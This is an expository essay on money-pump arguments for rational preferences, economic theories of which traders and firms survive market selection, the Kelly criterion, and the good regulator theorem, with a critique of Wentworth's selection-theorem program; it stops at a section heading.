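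Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this objection with a pump that works on agents who look ahead. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the exploiter tells her the whole plan in advance:

1. She may pay a dollar to keep her gold and end the session.
2. If she declines, she may swap the gold for wheat and end the session.
3. If she declines again, she may swap the gold for oil or keep it, and the session ends either way.

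She reasons backwards from the third offer, where she would take the oil. The second offer is therefore a choice between wheat and oil, and she would take the wheat. That makes the first offer a choice between wheat and her gold less a dollar. She would pay a dollar to turn wheat into gold, so she pays. Looking ahead has led her to pay a dollar for gold she could have kept for free.

An earlier pump for agents with foresight had the weakness that it depended on the trader trusting her own later judgment even after she had made an irrational choice. In this pump, the recommended choice always ends the session, so she never has to trust her judgment after a mistake.

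Critics can still deny the premise, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. Suppose the trader plans to refuse the first two offers and take the oil. When she is offered the wheat, she prefers it to the oil, but she sticks to her plan. She ends up with oil, which she prefers to gold, and keeps her dollar. On Gustafsson's view, options she has already passed up are sunk costs and shouldn't influence her. That may be right about rationality, but whether a given agent can keep to a plan depends on how it works. A selection process that selected against agents that get pumped might produce agents that keep to plans and still have circular preferences.

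Another reply is that "gold when I could have kept it for free" is a different and worse outcome than plain gold. The trader could then dislike the first offer without changing how she ranks the three goods. Gustafsson answers that if agents may divide outcomes as finely as they like, any sequence of choices is consistent. So there must be a rule about which differences she may care about, which is a further assumption about rationality that cannot be derived from the money pump itself.

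### Pumps for the other axioms

A circle is the easiest violation to exploit. A coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, may be indifferent within each pair but prefer three lumps to one. This breaks transitivity without any circle of strict preferences. We could pay her a cent to go from three lumps to two, pay her another to go from two to one, and charge her ten cents to go back to three. (As with the trader, a version for people with foresight needs more care.)

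The independence axiom was harder to defend this way. Economists had long repeated that anyone who violates it could be led to "make book against himself". Green (1987), in *"Making book against oneself," the Independence Axiom, and Nonlinear Utility Theory*, called this defense of expected utility "early but incorrect" and noted that apparently nobody had written it down. Green imagines an outsider who knows the agent's preferences, can reveal the outcome of a gamble in stages, and can offer at each stage to exchange what remains of it.

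People who give the popular answers in Allais's example are vulnerable to this. Suppose the trader holds option A in the second choice, which pays $1 million on tickets 1 to 11. She prefers option B, which pays $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, so she pays a small fee to swap. The outsider draws a ticket but at first announces only whether it is one of the first eleven. If it isn't, she gets nothing, as she would have with A. If it is, she now has a ten in eleven chance of $5 million. Suppose she would rather have $1 million for certain, so she pays a second fee to swap back. Whatever the ticket, she gets what A would have paid her, less the fees. If she would instead keep the gamble, the outsider can use the same trick on her first choice, starting from that choice's option B.

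Green proved that every violation of independence allows such a scheme, but only if the agent starts with a suitable gamble whose outcome the outsider can observe. If her initial wealth is certain, the scheme works only if she sometimes prefers a random choice between two lotteries to either lottery. Suppose she values each of two lotteries at $95 but a coin toss between them at $100. The outsider sells her the coin toss for $100, tosses the coin, and buys back whichever lottery she gets for $95. Agents who violate independence in other ways are safe when their initial wealth is certain. Green concluded that the scheme is grounds for dismissing their preferences only if there is reason to think that the dangerous starting gambles actually occur.

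Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, objects to the assumption that the agent forgets the risks she has already taken. In the best-known example, a mother has one treat for two children and prefers tossing a coin to giving it to either child outright. After the toss, the child who lost asks for another toss, pointing out that the mother prefers a toss to handing over the treat. The mother refuses, since both children have had their chance. Likewise, a trader who swapped A for B because of the risks she faced at the start can keep taking those risks into account after the first announcement. She then keeps B and never pays the second fee.

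This again denies separability, which philosophers still debate. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that if an agent values some ways of taking risks for their own sake, the outcomes of her choices over time aren't enough to show that those choices are irrational.

For the continuity axiom, Gustafsson offers only what he calls "almost" a money-pump argument. The difficulty is easy to see. A trader who would pay any price to remove the tiniest chance of ruin violates continuity, but she gets something for her money each time. (Gustafsson also defends a pump for completeness, which critics of the coherence argument about AI have contested.)

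Cubitt and Sugden (2001), in *On money pumps*, asked which kinds of behavior are invulnerable in general. They formally defined invulnerability and a requirement they call maximal opportunism, and showed that behavior can meet both while satisfying none of the standard consistency assumptions. Deriving an ordering of the options and the sure-thing principle takes two further conditions, combined with maximal opportunism. Inconsistent behavior might be safe if, for example, the trader follows her circle from gold to oil to wheat but refuses any trade that would return her to something she once held with less money than she had then. No single ranking of the three goods explains what she does, but this pump no longer works on her.

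### How much money shoppers expose to a pump

Ordinary shoppers do make inconsistent choices. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011), Echenique, Lee and Shum measured how much money an exploiter could make from such choices. Suppose that coffee costs $2 and cereal $1 in one month, and a shopper buys four units of coffee and one of cereal for $9. The next month the prices are reversed, and she buys one unit of coffee and four of cereal, again for $9. In each month she could have bought the other month's basket for $6. An exploiter who bought each basket in the month when it cost $6 and sold it to her in the other month for $9 would make $6 in total. The money pump index for this pair of purchases is that profit divided by the $18 she spent, or 33 percent.

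The data came from 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between June 1991 and June 1993. Echenique and colleagues grouped 104 weeks of food purchases into 26 four-week periods and looked for inconsistent cycles of two, three or four periods. They found at least one in 396 households. The typical violation was small, with an index of about 6 percent, or $12.80 of the average $213 spent on food each month. Violations were larger in households that were older, poorer, less educated or smaller.

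They then tested whether errors in the price data could explain the violations. The data recorded shelf prices, but some shoppers had used coupons. When they allowed for errors as large as the typical variation in coupon discounts, they could not reject the hypothesis that every household was consistent. But the test is lenient by construction, and it assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household in each period.

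Echenique and colleagues also simulated shoppers who divided the same budgets among the goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 were inconsistent, far fewer than among the real households. They saw this as a problem with using random choice as a benchmark, since random behavior can look very close to rational. But it also means that passing the consistency test is weak evidence of stable preferences. A later paper, *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024), gives the index a firmer theoretical basis by matching two definitions of a money pump to two definitions of utility maximization.

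The $12.80 is what a hypothetical exploiter could have extracted. Echenique and colleagues take no position on whether real exploiters would drive inconsistent consumers out of the market.

### Why competing exploiters leave nothing to collect

Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved that in a competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. The result holds whatever consumers believe about their own future behavior, and even if their preferences change from one period to the next. It does require those preferences to be time-separable, meaning that each period's consumption contributes its own term to utility.

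Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, gives an example. A consumer has 3 units of food for today, 2 for tomorrow and 1 for the day after. On any day, she gives all later days half the weight of that day. She wrongly expects that tomorrow she will care equally about the last two days. A lone arbitrageur can exploit this mistake, but several competing ones cannot:

| Food on days 1, 2 and 3 | One arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
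|---|---|---|
| Before trading | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the first day's trade | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the second day's trade | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

On the first day, the consumer trades to even out her food over the last two days. On the second, she changes her mind and moves some food back from the third day to the second. If she trades with the lone arbitrageur, she ends up with less food on all three days, and the arbitrageur keeps about a third of a unit. If arbitrageurs compete, they offer her better prices until no profit is left, and she loses nothing by changing her mind. Even the lone arbitrageur can't exploit a consumer who correctly predicts her own behavior.

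Competition prevents sure losses, but consumers can still end up with bad outcomes. If the same consumer starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units and trades in a competitive market, she ends up with 3, 2 and 1. The total is still 6, but she is worse off by her own standards on each of the three days. Companies can also profit from customers' mistakes without circular trading. Laibson gives the example of a $29.99 printer whose ink would cost $2,400 over four years of recommended use, and cites a survey in which 3 percent of printer buyers said they had known the ink price per page.

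Green suggested in 1987 that if people learn their preferences, exploitable ones "presumably would eventually disappear". Laibson distinguishes two arguments that economists build on this idea. One is that self-defeating trades bankrupt inconsistent consumers, who therefore matter little to the economy. The other is that such trades are rare, so the preferences behind them must be rare too. Both arguments fail in a competitive market that meets the theorem's conditions, because inconsistent consumers there lose nothing through Dutch books. Dutch books therefore don't drive them out of the market, and the absence of Dutch books is no evidence that everyone is consistent. An earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004), adds that when trading is costly, Dutch books are plausible only for agents with mistaken beliefs about their own future behavior.

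By 2007, economists had shown that the threat of exploitation depends on the agent's starting position, her ability to keep to a plan, and the exploiter's market power. Anyone who applied the threat to a new kind of agent would have had to establish all three. Gustafsson's defense of money pumps does not establish them. It relies on the principle that preferences are irrational if they would force an agent into irrational conduct in any possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson says the argument is not meant to show that circular preferences are likely to have bad effects. A selection process, however, can act only on losses that agents actually suffer.

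## Economists on which traders and organisms survive

Since about 1950, economists have asked who actually suffers such losses and who survives them. They studied companies first, then gamblers and investors, and later organisms. Their theorems are about selection itself, so they apply to it without a further step.

### Firms that behave as if they maximized profit

Critics of the standard theory of the firm pointed out that managers have neither the information nor the tools to maximize profit. *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) showed how economists could do without assuming that managers maximize it. When the future is uncertain, each action may lead to many different profits, so "maximize profit" is not a usable rule for managers. But firms that turn out to make money still survive, whatever their reasoning. Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago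 by randomly chosen roads, only one of which has gas stations. An economist who knows which road has them can predict where people will still be driving, even though none of the drivers knew.

A firm survives if it makes some profit, even if it could have made more, and to do that it only has to be better than its actual competitors. Alchian also attributed much of firms' success to luck, and borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Suppose a million pairs of Parisians toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops as soon as the two players are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A company can also last a long time by luck, so its age is weak evidence of good management.

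Milton Friedman went further in 1953, arguing that economists could assume firms maximize profit, however managers really make decisions. A firm's decisions might come from habit or chance, he wrote, but if they happen to match those of an informed profit maximizer, the firm will prosper and expand. Otherwise it will tend to lose resources. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, a 2017 introduction to a journal issue on the subject, calls this "as if" defense the extreme form of the argument. Alchian had claimed only that selection leads to relatively good behavior, not to the best.

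Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked under what conditions Friedman would be right. Winter (2016), in *Pursuing the Evolutionary Agenda in Economics and Management Research*, recalls that simple models of an evolving industry showed that Friedman's conclusion depends on several assumptions he had not mentioned. Hodgson (1994), in *Optimisation and Evolution*, notes that Winter's 1964 critique is less well known than Friedman's article.

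Selection can favor profit maximizers only if some firms already maximize profit, because, as Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection*, it can work only on behavior that is present. The best rule may also change, since a rule's profitability may depend on how many other firms follow it. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, Blume and Easley (2002) studied firms that can grow only by reinvesting their earnings. They proved that, under reasonable conditions, only profit maximizers survive. But as the survivors grow, they change prices, which changes which technologies are profitable. The economy can then cycle forever, and in one example it produces less than it could with the same resources. So in this model Friedman was right about which firms survive, but wrong to infer that the economy will end up like the one in textbooks.

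Even firms that maximize profit may not survive when they face risk. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner showed in 1999 that a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends, discounting later ones, will almost surely fail eventually. Such a firm keeps a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so sooner or later a run of losses uses up the reserve. Firms that follow certain other rules have some chance of lasting forever. A model by Denrell, Liu and Le Mens shows that selection can even favor less skilled firms if luck persists from one period to the next and is occasionally extreme.

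### The Kelly criterion and Breiman's theorem

John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, approached the problem of ruin through communication theory. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956), he imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire while bets are still open, but the wire sometimes garbles them. He proved that the maximum growth rate of the gambler's money, in doublings per bet, equals the rate at which the wire carries information, in bits per bet. If the teams are evenly matched and the wire is right 60 percent of the time, both rates are 0.029.

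To derive the best stake, suppose that each bet is at even money and wins with probability 0.6, and that the gambler always stakes the same fraction f of current wealth. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses,

wealth = starting wealth × (1 + f)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. By the law of large numbers, the share of wins approaches 0.6, so the average growth in log wealth per bet approaches

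g(f) = 0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

The slope of g is 0.6/(1 + f) − 0.4/(1 − f), which is zero when f = 0.2. For even-money bets in general, the best fraction is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing.

| Stake on each bet | Average log growth per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets, starting with $100 | Expected wealth after 100 bets, starting with $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 0.0201 | $749 | $5,050 |
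| 50 percent | −0.034 | $3.34 | $1.4 million |
| Everything | Minus infinity | $0 | $8.3 billion |

The two right-hand columns rank the gamblers in opposite orders, because expected wealth includes a few very unlikely runs of luck with enormous winnings. The $8.3 billion comes entirely from the possibility of winning all 100 bets, which has a chance of less than 1 in 10^22 and would bring in about 10^32 dollars.

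Kelly stressed that his rule follows from the fact that winnings multiply and has nothing to do with how the gambler values money. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should stake the whole dollar on the outcome with the highest expected return. He would then almost surely get ahead of anyone who divided the dollar differently.

Kelly compared his gambler only with others who always bet in fixed proportions. In 1961 the statistician Leo Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, allowed rivals to use any strategy, including one that changes with time or with past results. He proved that if a rival's strategy does not become close to Kelly's in the long run, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's almost surely grows without limit. He also showed that the Kelly bettor's expected time to reach a large enough target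 fortune is about as short as anyone's.

A later paper, *Optimal strategies for repeated games*, extends these results to more general bets. It shows that the expected ratio of any rival's wealth to the Kelly bettor's is never more than 1. The rivals in the table have far higher expected wealth, but their big wins count for less in the ratio because they come when the Kelly bettor has also won. After one bet, for example, a gambler who staked everything has either twice her starting money or nothing, while the Kelly bettor has 1.2 or 0.8 times the same starting sum. The expected ratio is 0.6 × 2/1.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.

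These results don't show that anyone ought to follow the rule. Kelly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. Breiman found that someone who wants the best chance of reaching a given sum within a given number of bets needs a different strategy. The rule's advantage may also take many bets to appear. After 100 bets, a gambler who stakes half their money each time still has about a 6 percent chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor.

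### Wealth shares as probabilities

Kelly's gambler bets at odds set by someone else, but in a market the odds depend on the traders, and those who grow richer gain more influence over prices. In the 1960s, the economists Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner argued that good forecasters would take money from bad ones, bringing prices closer to assets' true values.

Blume and Easley (2008) illustrate this with a simple case in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*. In each round either A or B happens, and traders can buy A tickets, which pay $1 if A happens, and B tickets, which pay $1 if B happens. The traders all have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, so each saves the same fraction of her wealth. Like Kelly's gambler, she divides her savings between the two tickets in proportion to the probabilities she assigns to A and B. The price of an A ticket is then the average of the traders' probabilities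 for A, weighted by their wealth.

Suppose the true probability of A is 0.6. An accurate trader believes this, a mistaken trader believes 0.5, and they start with equal wealth, so an A ticket costs 55 cents. If A happens, the accurate trader's share of the wealth rises from 50 percent to 0.5 × 0.6/0.55, or about 54.5 percent. Now suppose a statistician who doesn't trade starts out thinking that the probability of A is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.5. After seeing A, the statistician's posterior for 0.6 under Bayes' rule is also 0.5 × 0.6/0.55. The calculations match in every round and for any number of traders. Each trader's share of the wealth equals the probability the statistician gives to that trader's hypothesis, and the price of an A ticket equals the probability the statistician gives to A.

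The log of the accurate trader's wealth relative to the mistaken trader's grows on average by

0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.0201

per round. This is the same number as the Kelly bettor's growth rate, because even-money odds are the odds that a market of people who believe 0.5 would set. It is also the relative entropy of the true probabilities with respect to the mistaken ones, a standard measure of how wrong a belief is. After 100 rounds in which A happened 60 times, the accurate trader has 88 percent of the wealth. But luck still matters at that stage, and there is about an 18 percent chance that the mistaken trader is ahead.

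If no trader's beliefs are exactly right, the market price comes to reflect the beliefs of the most accurate trader. Suppose there are only two traders, who believe the probability of A is 0.5 and 0.7. While they are equally rich, an A ticket costs 60 cents, which matches the true probability of 0.6. But 0.5 is slightly closer to the truth than 0.7, with a relative entropy of 0.0201 against 0.0226. The trader who believes 0.5 therefore very slowly gains nearly all the wealth, and the price falls to 50 cents. In *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, Massari points out that a market which selects the single most accurate trader loses the benefit of opposite biases that cancel out. The paper gives conditions under which some of this benefit survives because some traders let the market consensus influence their beliefs.

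### When accurate beliefs win

These traders all have logarithmic utility, and others might not fare the same way. Blume and Easley showed in 1992 that if everyone saves at the same rate, those who maximize expected log wealth eventually own everything. But Sandroni (2000) notes in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* that if nobody follows this rule, the most accurate forecasters need not become the richest. A trader whose choices are consistent with maximizing expected utility can lose everything to one whose choices are not.

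Different results follow when traders also choose how much to save. Sandroni and Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, found that attitudes to risk then make no difference to survival, provided that markets are complete, meaning that traders can bet on every event. Each trader has a survival index:

index = ln(discount factor) − relative entropy of the truth with respect to her beliefs.

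A trader's discount factor is the weight she gives to the next period compared with this one. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market eventually consumes almost nothing.

Risk attitudes don't affect which traders survive because each trader in a complete market buys more consumption for the courses of events she thinks likely. In the long run, an accurate trader will have given the actual course of events a much higher probability than a mistaken trader did. The ratio of the two probabilities grows exponentially, so no fixed difference in caution can offset it.

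Patience can make up for inaccurate beliefs. An accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.95 has an index of −0.051. A trader who believes the probability is 0.5 but has a discount factor of 0.98 has an index of −0.020 − 0.020 = −0.040, so she drives out the accurate trader. If total wealth is constant, the price then settles at the wrong value. Traders with accurate beliefs are certain to drive out those with inaccurate beliefs only when all are equally patient.

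Traders can vanish even if they learn the truth. Among equally patient Bayesian traders whose hypotheses include the true one, those with more parameters to estimate learn more slowly, and under certain technical conditions they vanish.

The total amount available to consume must also stay within fixed limits. In an economy that grows without limit, the curvature of the traders' utility functions again affects which traders survive.

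The result fails most clearly when markets are incomplete. Blume and Easley constructed a case with two equally patient buyers and one asset, which returns $2 for every dollar invested. One buyer wrongly believes that it returns $3 and therefore saves more. The other knows the truth but has no way to bet against the optimist. Her share of their combined wealth falls from 50 percent in period 1 to about 2.5 percent in period 10, although she saves the amount that is best by her own standards. The economist Tarek Coury shows more generally that incomplete markets select for a range of beliefs, some of which never converge to the truth. Sandroni found, as Blume and Easley mention, that incomplete markets still favor traders with logarithmic utility and correct beliefs, so Kelly's rule may be more robust than accuracy alone.

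Consistent preferences are not always necessary for survival either. Scott Condie studied ambiguity-averse traders, who consider a set of probability distributions and choose the portfolio with the highest worst-case expected utility across that set, which violates Savage's axioms. If the economy's total wealth is certain, such traders can survive alongside accurate expected utility maximizers by holding riskless portfolios, though they have no effect on prices. If total wealth is uncertain and the true distribution lies well inside their set, they do not survive.

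### Risks that a whole population shares

Natural selection rewards descendants instead of wealth. The economist Arthur Robson showed in 1996 that whether evolved creatures maximize their expected number of offspring depends on whether they share the same risks.

Suppose an insect lives for one season and reproduces without mating. The bold type leaves 1.5 surviving offspring on average if it is lucky and 0.5 if it isn't. The cautious type leaves 1.2 or 0.8. The chance of good luck is 0.6, so the bold type faces the same gamble as the gambler who stakes a half, and the cautious type faces the same gamble as the one who stakes a fifth.

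If each insect's luck is independent, perhaps because each feeds on a different plant, about 60 percent of the bold insects in a large population do well every season. The bold type multiplies by 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.1 per season, the cautious type by only 1.04, and the bold insects take over. But if luck depends on weather that all the insects share, the entire bold type multiplies by 1.5 in a good season and by 0.5 in a bad one. Its average log growth is −0.034 per season, so it dies out even though it has more expected offspring than the cautious type.

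In general, selection favors the type with the highest expected logarithm of average offspring, where the average is over individual luck and the expectation is over shared conditions. An animal shaped by this process would dislike a shared risk more than an individual risk with the same odds, and would even accept worse odds to avoid sharing the risk. With a 55 percent chance of individual luck, the bold insects would still multiply by 1.05 per season.

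The agent in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem makes no such distinction if the outcomes are numbers of her own offspring, because she considers only those numbers and their probabilities. We can restore expected utility by counting her offspring relative to the rest of the population, but then the value of an outcome depends on how many offspring the others have.

A similar distinction underlies a dispute about overconfident investors. In 1991, J. Bradford DeLong and colleagues argued that such investors could thrive as a group even if nearly all of them failed, because a few lucky ones would grow rich fast enough. Blume and Easley replied that this argument holds only if there are infinitely many investors. In their own simple model, every overconfident investor in a finite group eventually loses her share of the wealth, and so does the group. Insects are different because a lucky insect's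 offspring each have their own luck in the next season, whereas a lucky investor's whole fortune depends on her next bet.

Robson also asked why natural selection would produce utility functions when it could give animals a fixed response to each situation. In 2001 he answered that fixed responses fail when animals keep meeting new gambles. An animal that attaches values to outcomes and learns the odds from experience can cope with gambles its ancestors never faced. His argument is about what is inside the animal, which the market theorems leave open.

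### What the selection theorem program adds

Wentworth says that the Kelly criterion gives a reason to expect that those who maximize their expected log wealth will be selected, but no philosophical reason to want it to be high. Kelly had already separated his rule from the gambler's values in 1956, and Breiman proved the long-run result in 1961. Wentworth gives the criterion the same type signature as the coherence theorems, except that utility is fixed as the logarithm of wealth. This makes the criterion easier to compare with the other results on his list, but doesn't add to the mathematics.

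Wentworth also remarks that a market of Kelly bettors is equivalent to a single Bayesian expected utility maximizer, although markets in general are not. Blume and Easley had published the Bayesian part of this by 1993. Wentworth's list of existing selection theorems omits Blume and Easley, Sandroni, and Robson.

The omission matters most for Wentworth's step from coherence theorems to selection, where he argues that better strategies should displace the rest if they are available, all else equal. This generalizes Friedman's argument and includes Alchian's caution that selection acts only on the strategies available. Economists have since worked out much of what "all else equal" has to cover, including savings, patience, the bets on offer, the growth of the economy and whether a population shares its risks, so the program adds little to what specialists in market selection already know about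 who survives.

Blume and Easley compare a trader's rule of behavior to a phenotype, the observable traits on which natural selection acts, and they don't ask what internal structure produces it. Robson's work on utility functions comes closest to the program's question about internal structure, and a theorem that extended it from utilities to world models would interest economists too.

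## The good regulator theorem and the internal model principle

Unlike most economists who study survival, cyberneticians wanted to know what is inside an agent. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Of the older results on Wentworth's list, this good regulator theorem sounds most like a claim about structure. In the same decade, control engineers developed the internal model principle, which has a similar slogan but more careful mathematics.

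### The law of requisite variety

The theorem grew out of earlier work by W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and pioneer of cybernetics. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) describes how organisms keep essential variables, such as blood volume, within the limits compatible with life. A regulator counteracts disturbances that threaten to push these variables out of range. Ashby linked regulation to selection, since an organism with a better regulator has, other things being equal, a greater chance of survival.

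A good regulator keeps disturbances from showing in the outcome. If an air conditioner works well and the blinds are drawn, nobody in the room can tell whether it is hot outside. To find the limits of regulation, Ashby imagined a game between D (the disturbance) and R (the regulator). D chooses a row of a table, and R, who has seen D's choice, chooses a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

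| D's choice | R replies α | R replies β | R replies γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

R can always produce outcome a by replying β to 1, α to 2 and γ to 3. Without γ, R cannot produce a when D's move is 3.

In this table, no outcome appears twice in the same column, so if R gives the same reply to two different disturbances, the outcomes must differ. With c replies, R can therefore produce the same outcome for at most c disturbances, so r disturbances must lead to at least r/c different outcomes. With three disturbances and two replies, r/c is 1.5, so R cannot reduce the number of outcomes below two. Ashby called this limit the law of requisite variety.

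He also gave a version in terms of entropy, which measures in bits how uncertain a variable is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and something certain has an entropy of 0. Under a condition similar to the one on the columns,

entropy of the outcome ≥ entropy of the disturbance − entropy of R's replies.

Ashby read this to mean that a regulator can remove no more uncertainty than its capacity as a communication channel allows. One of his exercises concerns an insect that faces ten dangers, each of which may or may not be present in any given second. To know which are present, the insect needs at most 10 bits per second. Its optic nerve has a hundred fibers that can each carry 20 bits per second, for a total of 2,000, which is more than enough.

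Ashby wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment" because it concerns only the possible arrangements of a table, but a real situation may not have such a table. A tortoise's shell protects it from many kinds of blow without any varied response, and Ashby's extended law subtracts a constant to account for such passive protection. People often leave out the constant and claim that a controller always needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it faces. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a bacterium as a counterexample. It has only two actions, moving at random faster or slower, yet it copes with many different poisons and sources of food.

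The law limits what a regulator with too few responses can achieve. It doesn't show what a successful regulator must be like, beyond having enough responses.

### The theorem and its proof

Conant and Ashby considered a system S, a regulator R and an outcome Z. When a hunter shoots at a pheasant, for example, S includes the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is whether the shot hits. Each combination of a system state and a regulator action leads to one outcome. The regulator's behavior consists of a probability for each action in each state of the system, and regulation is successful if the entropy of Z,

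H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

is as low as it can be.

A commuter looks out of the window each morning and decides whether to take an umbrella. It rains on 40 percent of days.

| | Takes the umbrella | Leaves it at home |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | dry | wet |
| No rain | dry | wet only if it rains, so dry |

Suppose she takes the umbrella on only three quarters of rainy days. She then gets wet on 0.4 × 0.25 = 10 percent of all days, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.47 bits. Taking the umbrella on more of the rainy days makes the odds more lopsided and lowers the entropy, which reaches zero if she always takes it in the rain.

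To prove the general lemma, suppose that in some state of the system a regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to one outcome and sometimes an action that leads to another. Across all states, one of these outcomes is at least as likely as the other. In that one state, we can shift a little probability towards the action that leads to that outcome. This makes the overall probabilities of the two outcomes more unequal without changing any others, which always lowers the entropy. So the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator must produce a single outcome in each state of the system, which means that Z is a function of S.

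The lemma allows the regulator to take different actions in the same state. On days without rain, the commuter could toss a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, and the entropy would still be zero. Conant and Ashby's last step is to choose, for each state, one of the actions the regulator sometimes takes there and have the regulator take it every time. The outcomes stay the same, and the action is now a function of the system's state. They call a regulator of this kind the simplest, and their theorem is that a mapping from S to R relates the system's states to the simplest optimal regulator's actions.

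The proof is valid, but the result is modest. *An Introduction to Cybernetics* had come close to it fourteen years earlier by observing that the lower limit on the outcome's entropy is smallest when the disturbance fully determines R's reply. A shorter proof also shows that a regulator without randomness can be optimal. The probabilities of the outcomes depend linearly on those of the actions, and entropy is concave, so it reaches its minimum at a corner of the set of possible regulators, where every probability is 0 or 1.

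### From "function of" to "model of"

The paper's title refers to every good regulator, but the theorem covers only the simplest ones. Conant and Ashby acknowledge this, and call all optimal regulators that are not models "unnecessarily complex". The commuter who tosses a coin on dry days is one of these regulators, and stays as dry as anyone. "Simple" means only that the regulator's actions involve no randomness, so an enormous table of instructions would count as simple. Thobani, in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, points out that a regulator without randomness could be harder to design than one with it.

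The word "model" is more problematic. In the theorem, R is a model of S if R is any function of S, including a constant. A commuter who takes her umbrella every day is an optimal, deterministic regulator, but she doesn't need to check the weather, and nobody could learn anything about it from her umbrella.

Thobani gives a golf example in which S is the location of the hole, R is the angle of the putter, and the green slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle. A golfer who always holds the putter at 63 degrees is then an optimal regulator of the simplest kind. By the theorem's definition, the angle is a model of the hole's location, even though the two are unrelated.

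Conant and Ashby knew that "model" was hard to define. They started with a tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral and moved by small steps to a subway map, on which only the connections are right, without finding a natural boundary. They remarked that by adjusting the definitions one could prove "practically any assertion one likes (such as that in our title)", but they thought the case covered by their own definition was worth stating. In the abstract, however, they claim that the regulator must be isomorphic with the system. Isomorphism usually means a one-to-one correspondence, and the umbrella example shows that the proof does not establish one.

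The proof also lets the regulator's action depend directly on the full, true state of the system, just as the commuter can see the rain. If she had to decide at breakfast from a gray sky, she would need to infer the coming weather from incomplete evidence, and one would expect that inference to involve something worth calling a model. Organisms and traders are usually in this position, but the theorem does not cover partly reliable evidence or the question of what to remember.

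Finally, a regulator can achieve low entropy and still fail. If the commuter jumps into a pond outside her office every morning, she is certain to be wet, so the entropy is zero and by this standard she regulates as well as someone who is always dry. Conant and Ashby noticed that very different distributions of outcomes can have the same minimal entropy, but assumed this away to simplify the proof. Thobani mentions a charitable reading, on which the hard part is keeping the outcome within a narrow range, and where that range should lie is a matter of choice. This reading works for a thermostat with a dial but not for natural selection, because an animal can't survive with its body temperature held at 60°C.

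One can easily replace entropy with expected utility, but the theorem then becomes almost obvious. An agent that sees the state of the world and knows what each action leads to can choose one best action for each state and always take it. It may even choose the same action in every state.

Readers have had trouble finding all this in the paper, which uses unusual notation and several diagrams. The mathematician John Baez struggled with it in 2016 and reconstructed the argument in a blog post. He, too, found that the paper does not prove what its title claims. Wentworth, Alfred Harwood, and Nathaniel Virgo and colleagues have since proposed new versions of the theorem.

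### Citations as proof that brains need models

Conant and Ashby thought the theorem could be the basis for a "theoretical neurology" that would predict how the brain operates and give experimenters something to look for. They concluded that the brain "must" model its environment, and that this was no longer in question.

Other researchers have cited the paper more than 1,700 times, and many have taken this conclusion at face value. Thobani collected examples from psychology, neuroscience and robotics. In 2013, the psychologist Martin Seligman and three colleagues cited the theorem to argue that a brain must build and use a model of its physical and social environment. They meant a model that people use to imagine possible futures. Steven Piantadosi cited the theorem in 2021 for the claim that a good controller must contain a model. Christopher Atkeson cited it in a 2020 paper advising new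 robotics students, for the claim that learning an optimal policy entails learning a model.

*From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) rejects the use of the good regulator theorem to argue that machines could be conscious, but accepts the reading that regulation requires an internal model. Complexity scientists still regard Conant and Ashby's paper as a classic. Crutchfield's *Requisite Complexity* is a modern commentary on it, written for the Santa Fe Institute's collection of foundational papers in the field. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) credits Conant and Ashby with inspiring many people, but finds the theorem of little immediate use for neural networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

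In particular, the theorem does not support Seligman's claim. Imagining a future requires representing events that have not happened, but the theorem concerns only how the regulator's action depends on the current state. Brains may well contain models, but other evidence is needed to show that they do.

### Why a heater needs a memory of the draft

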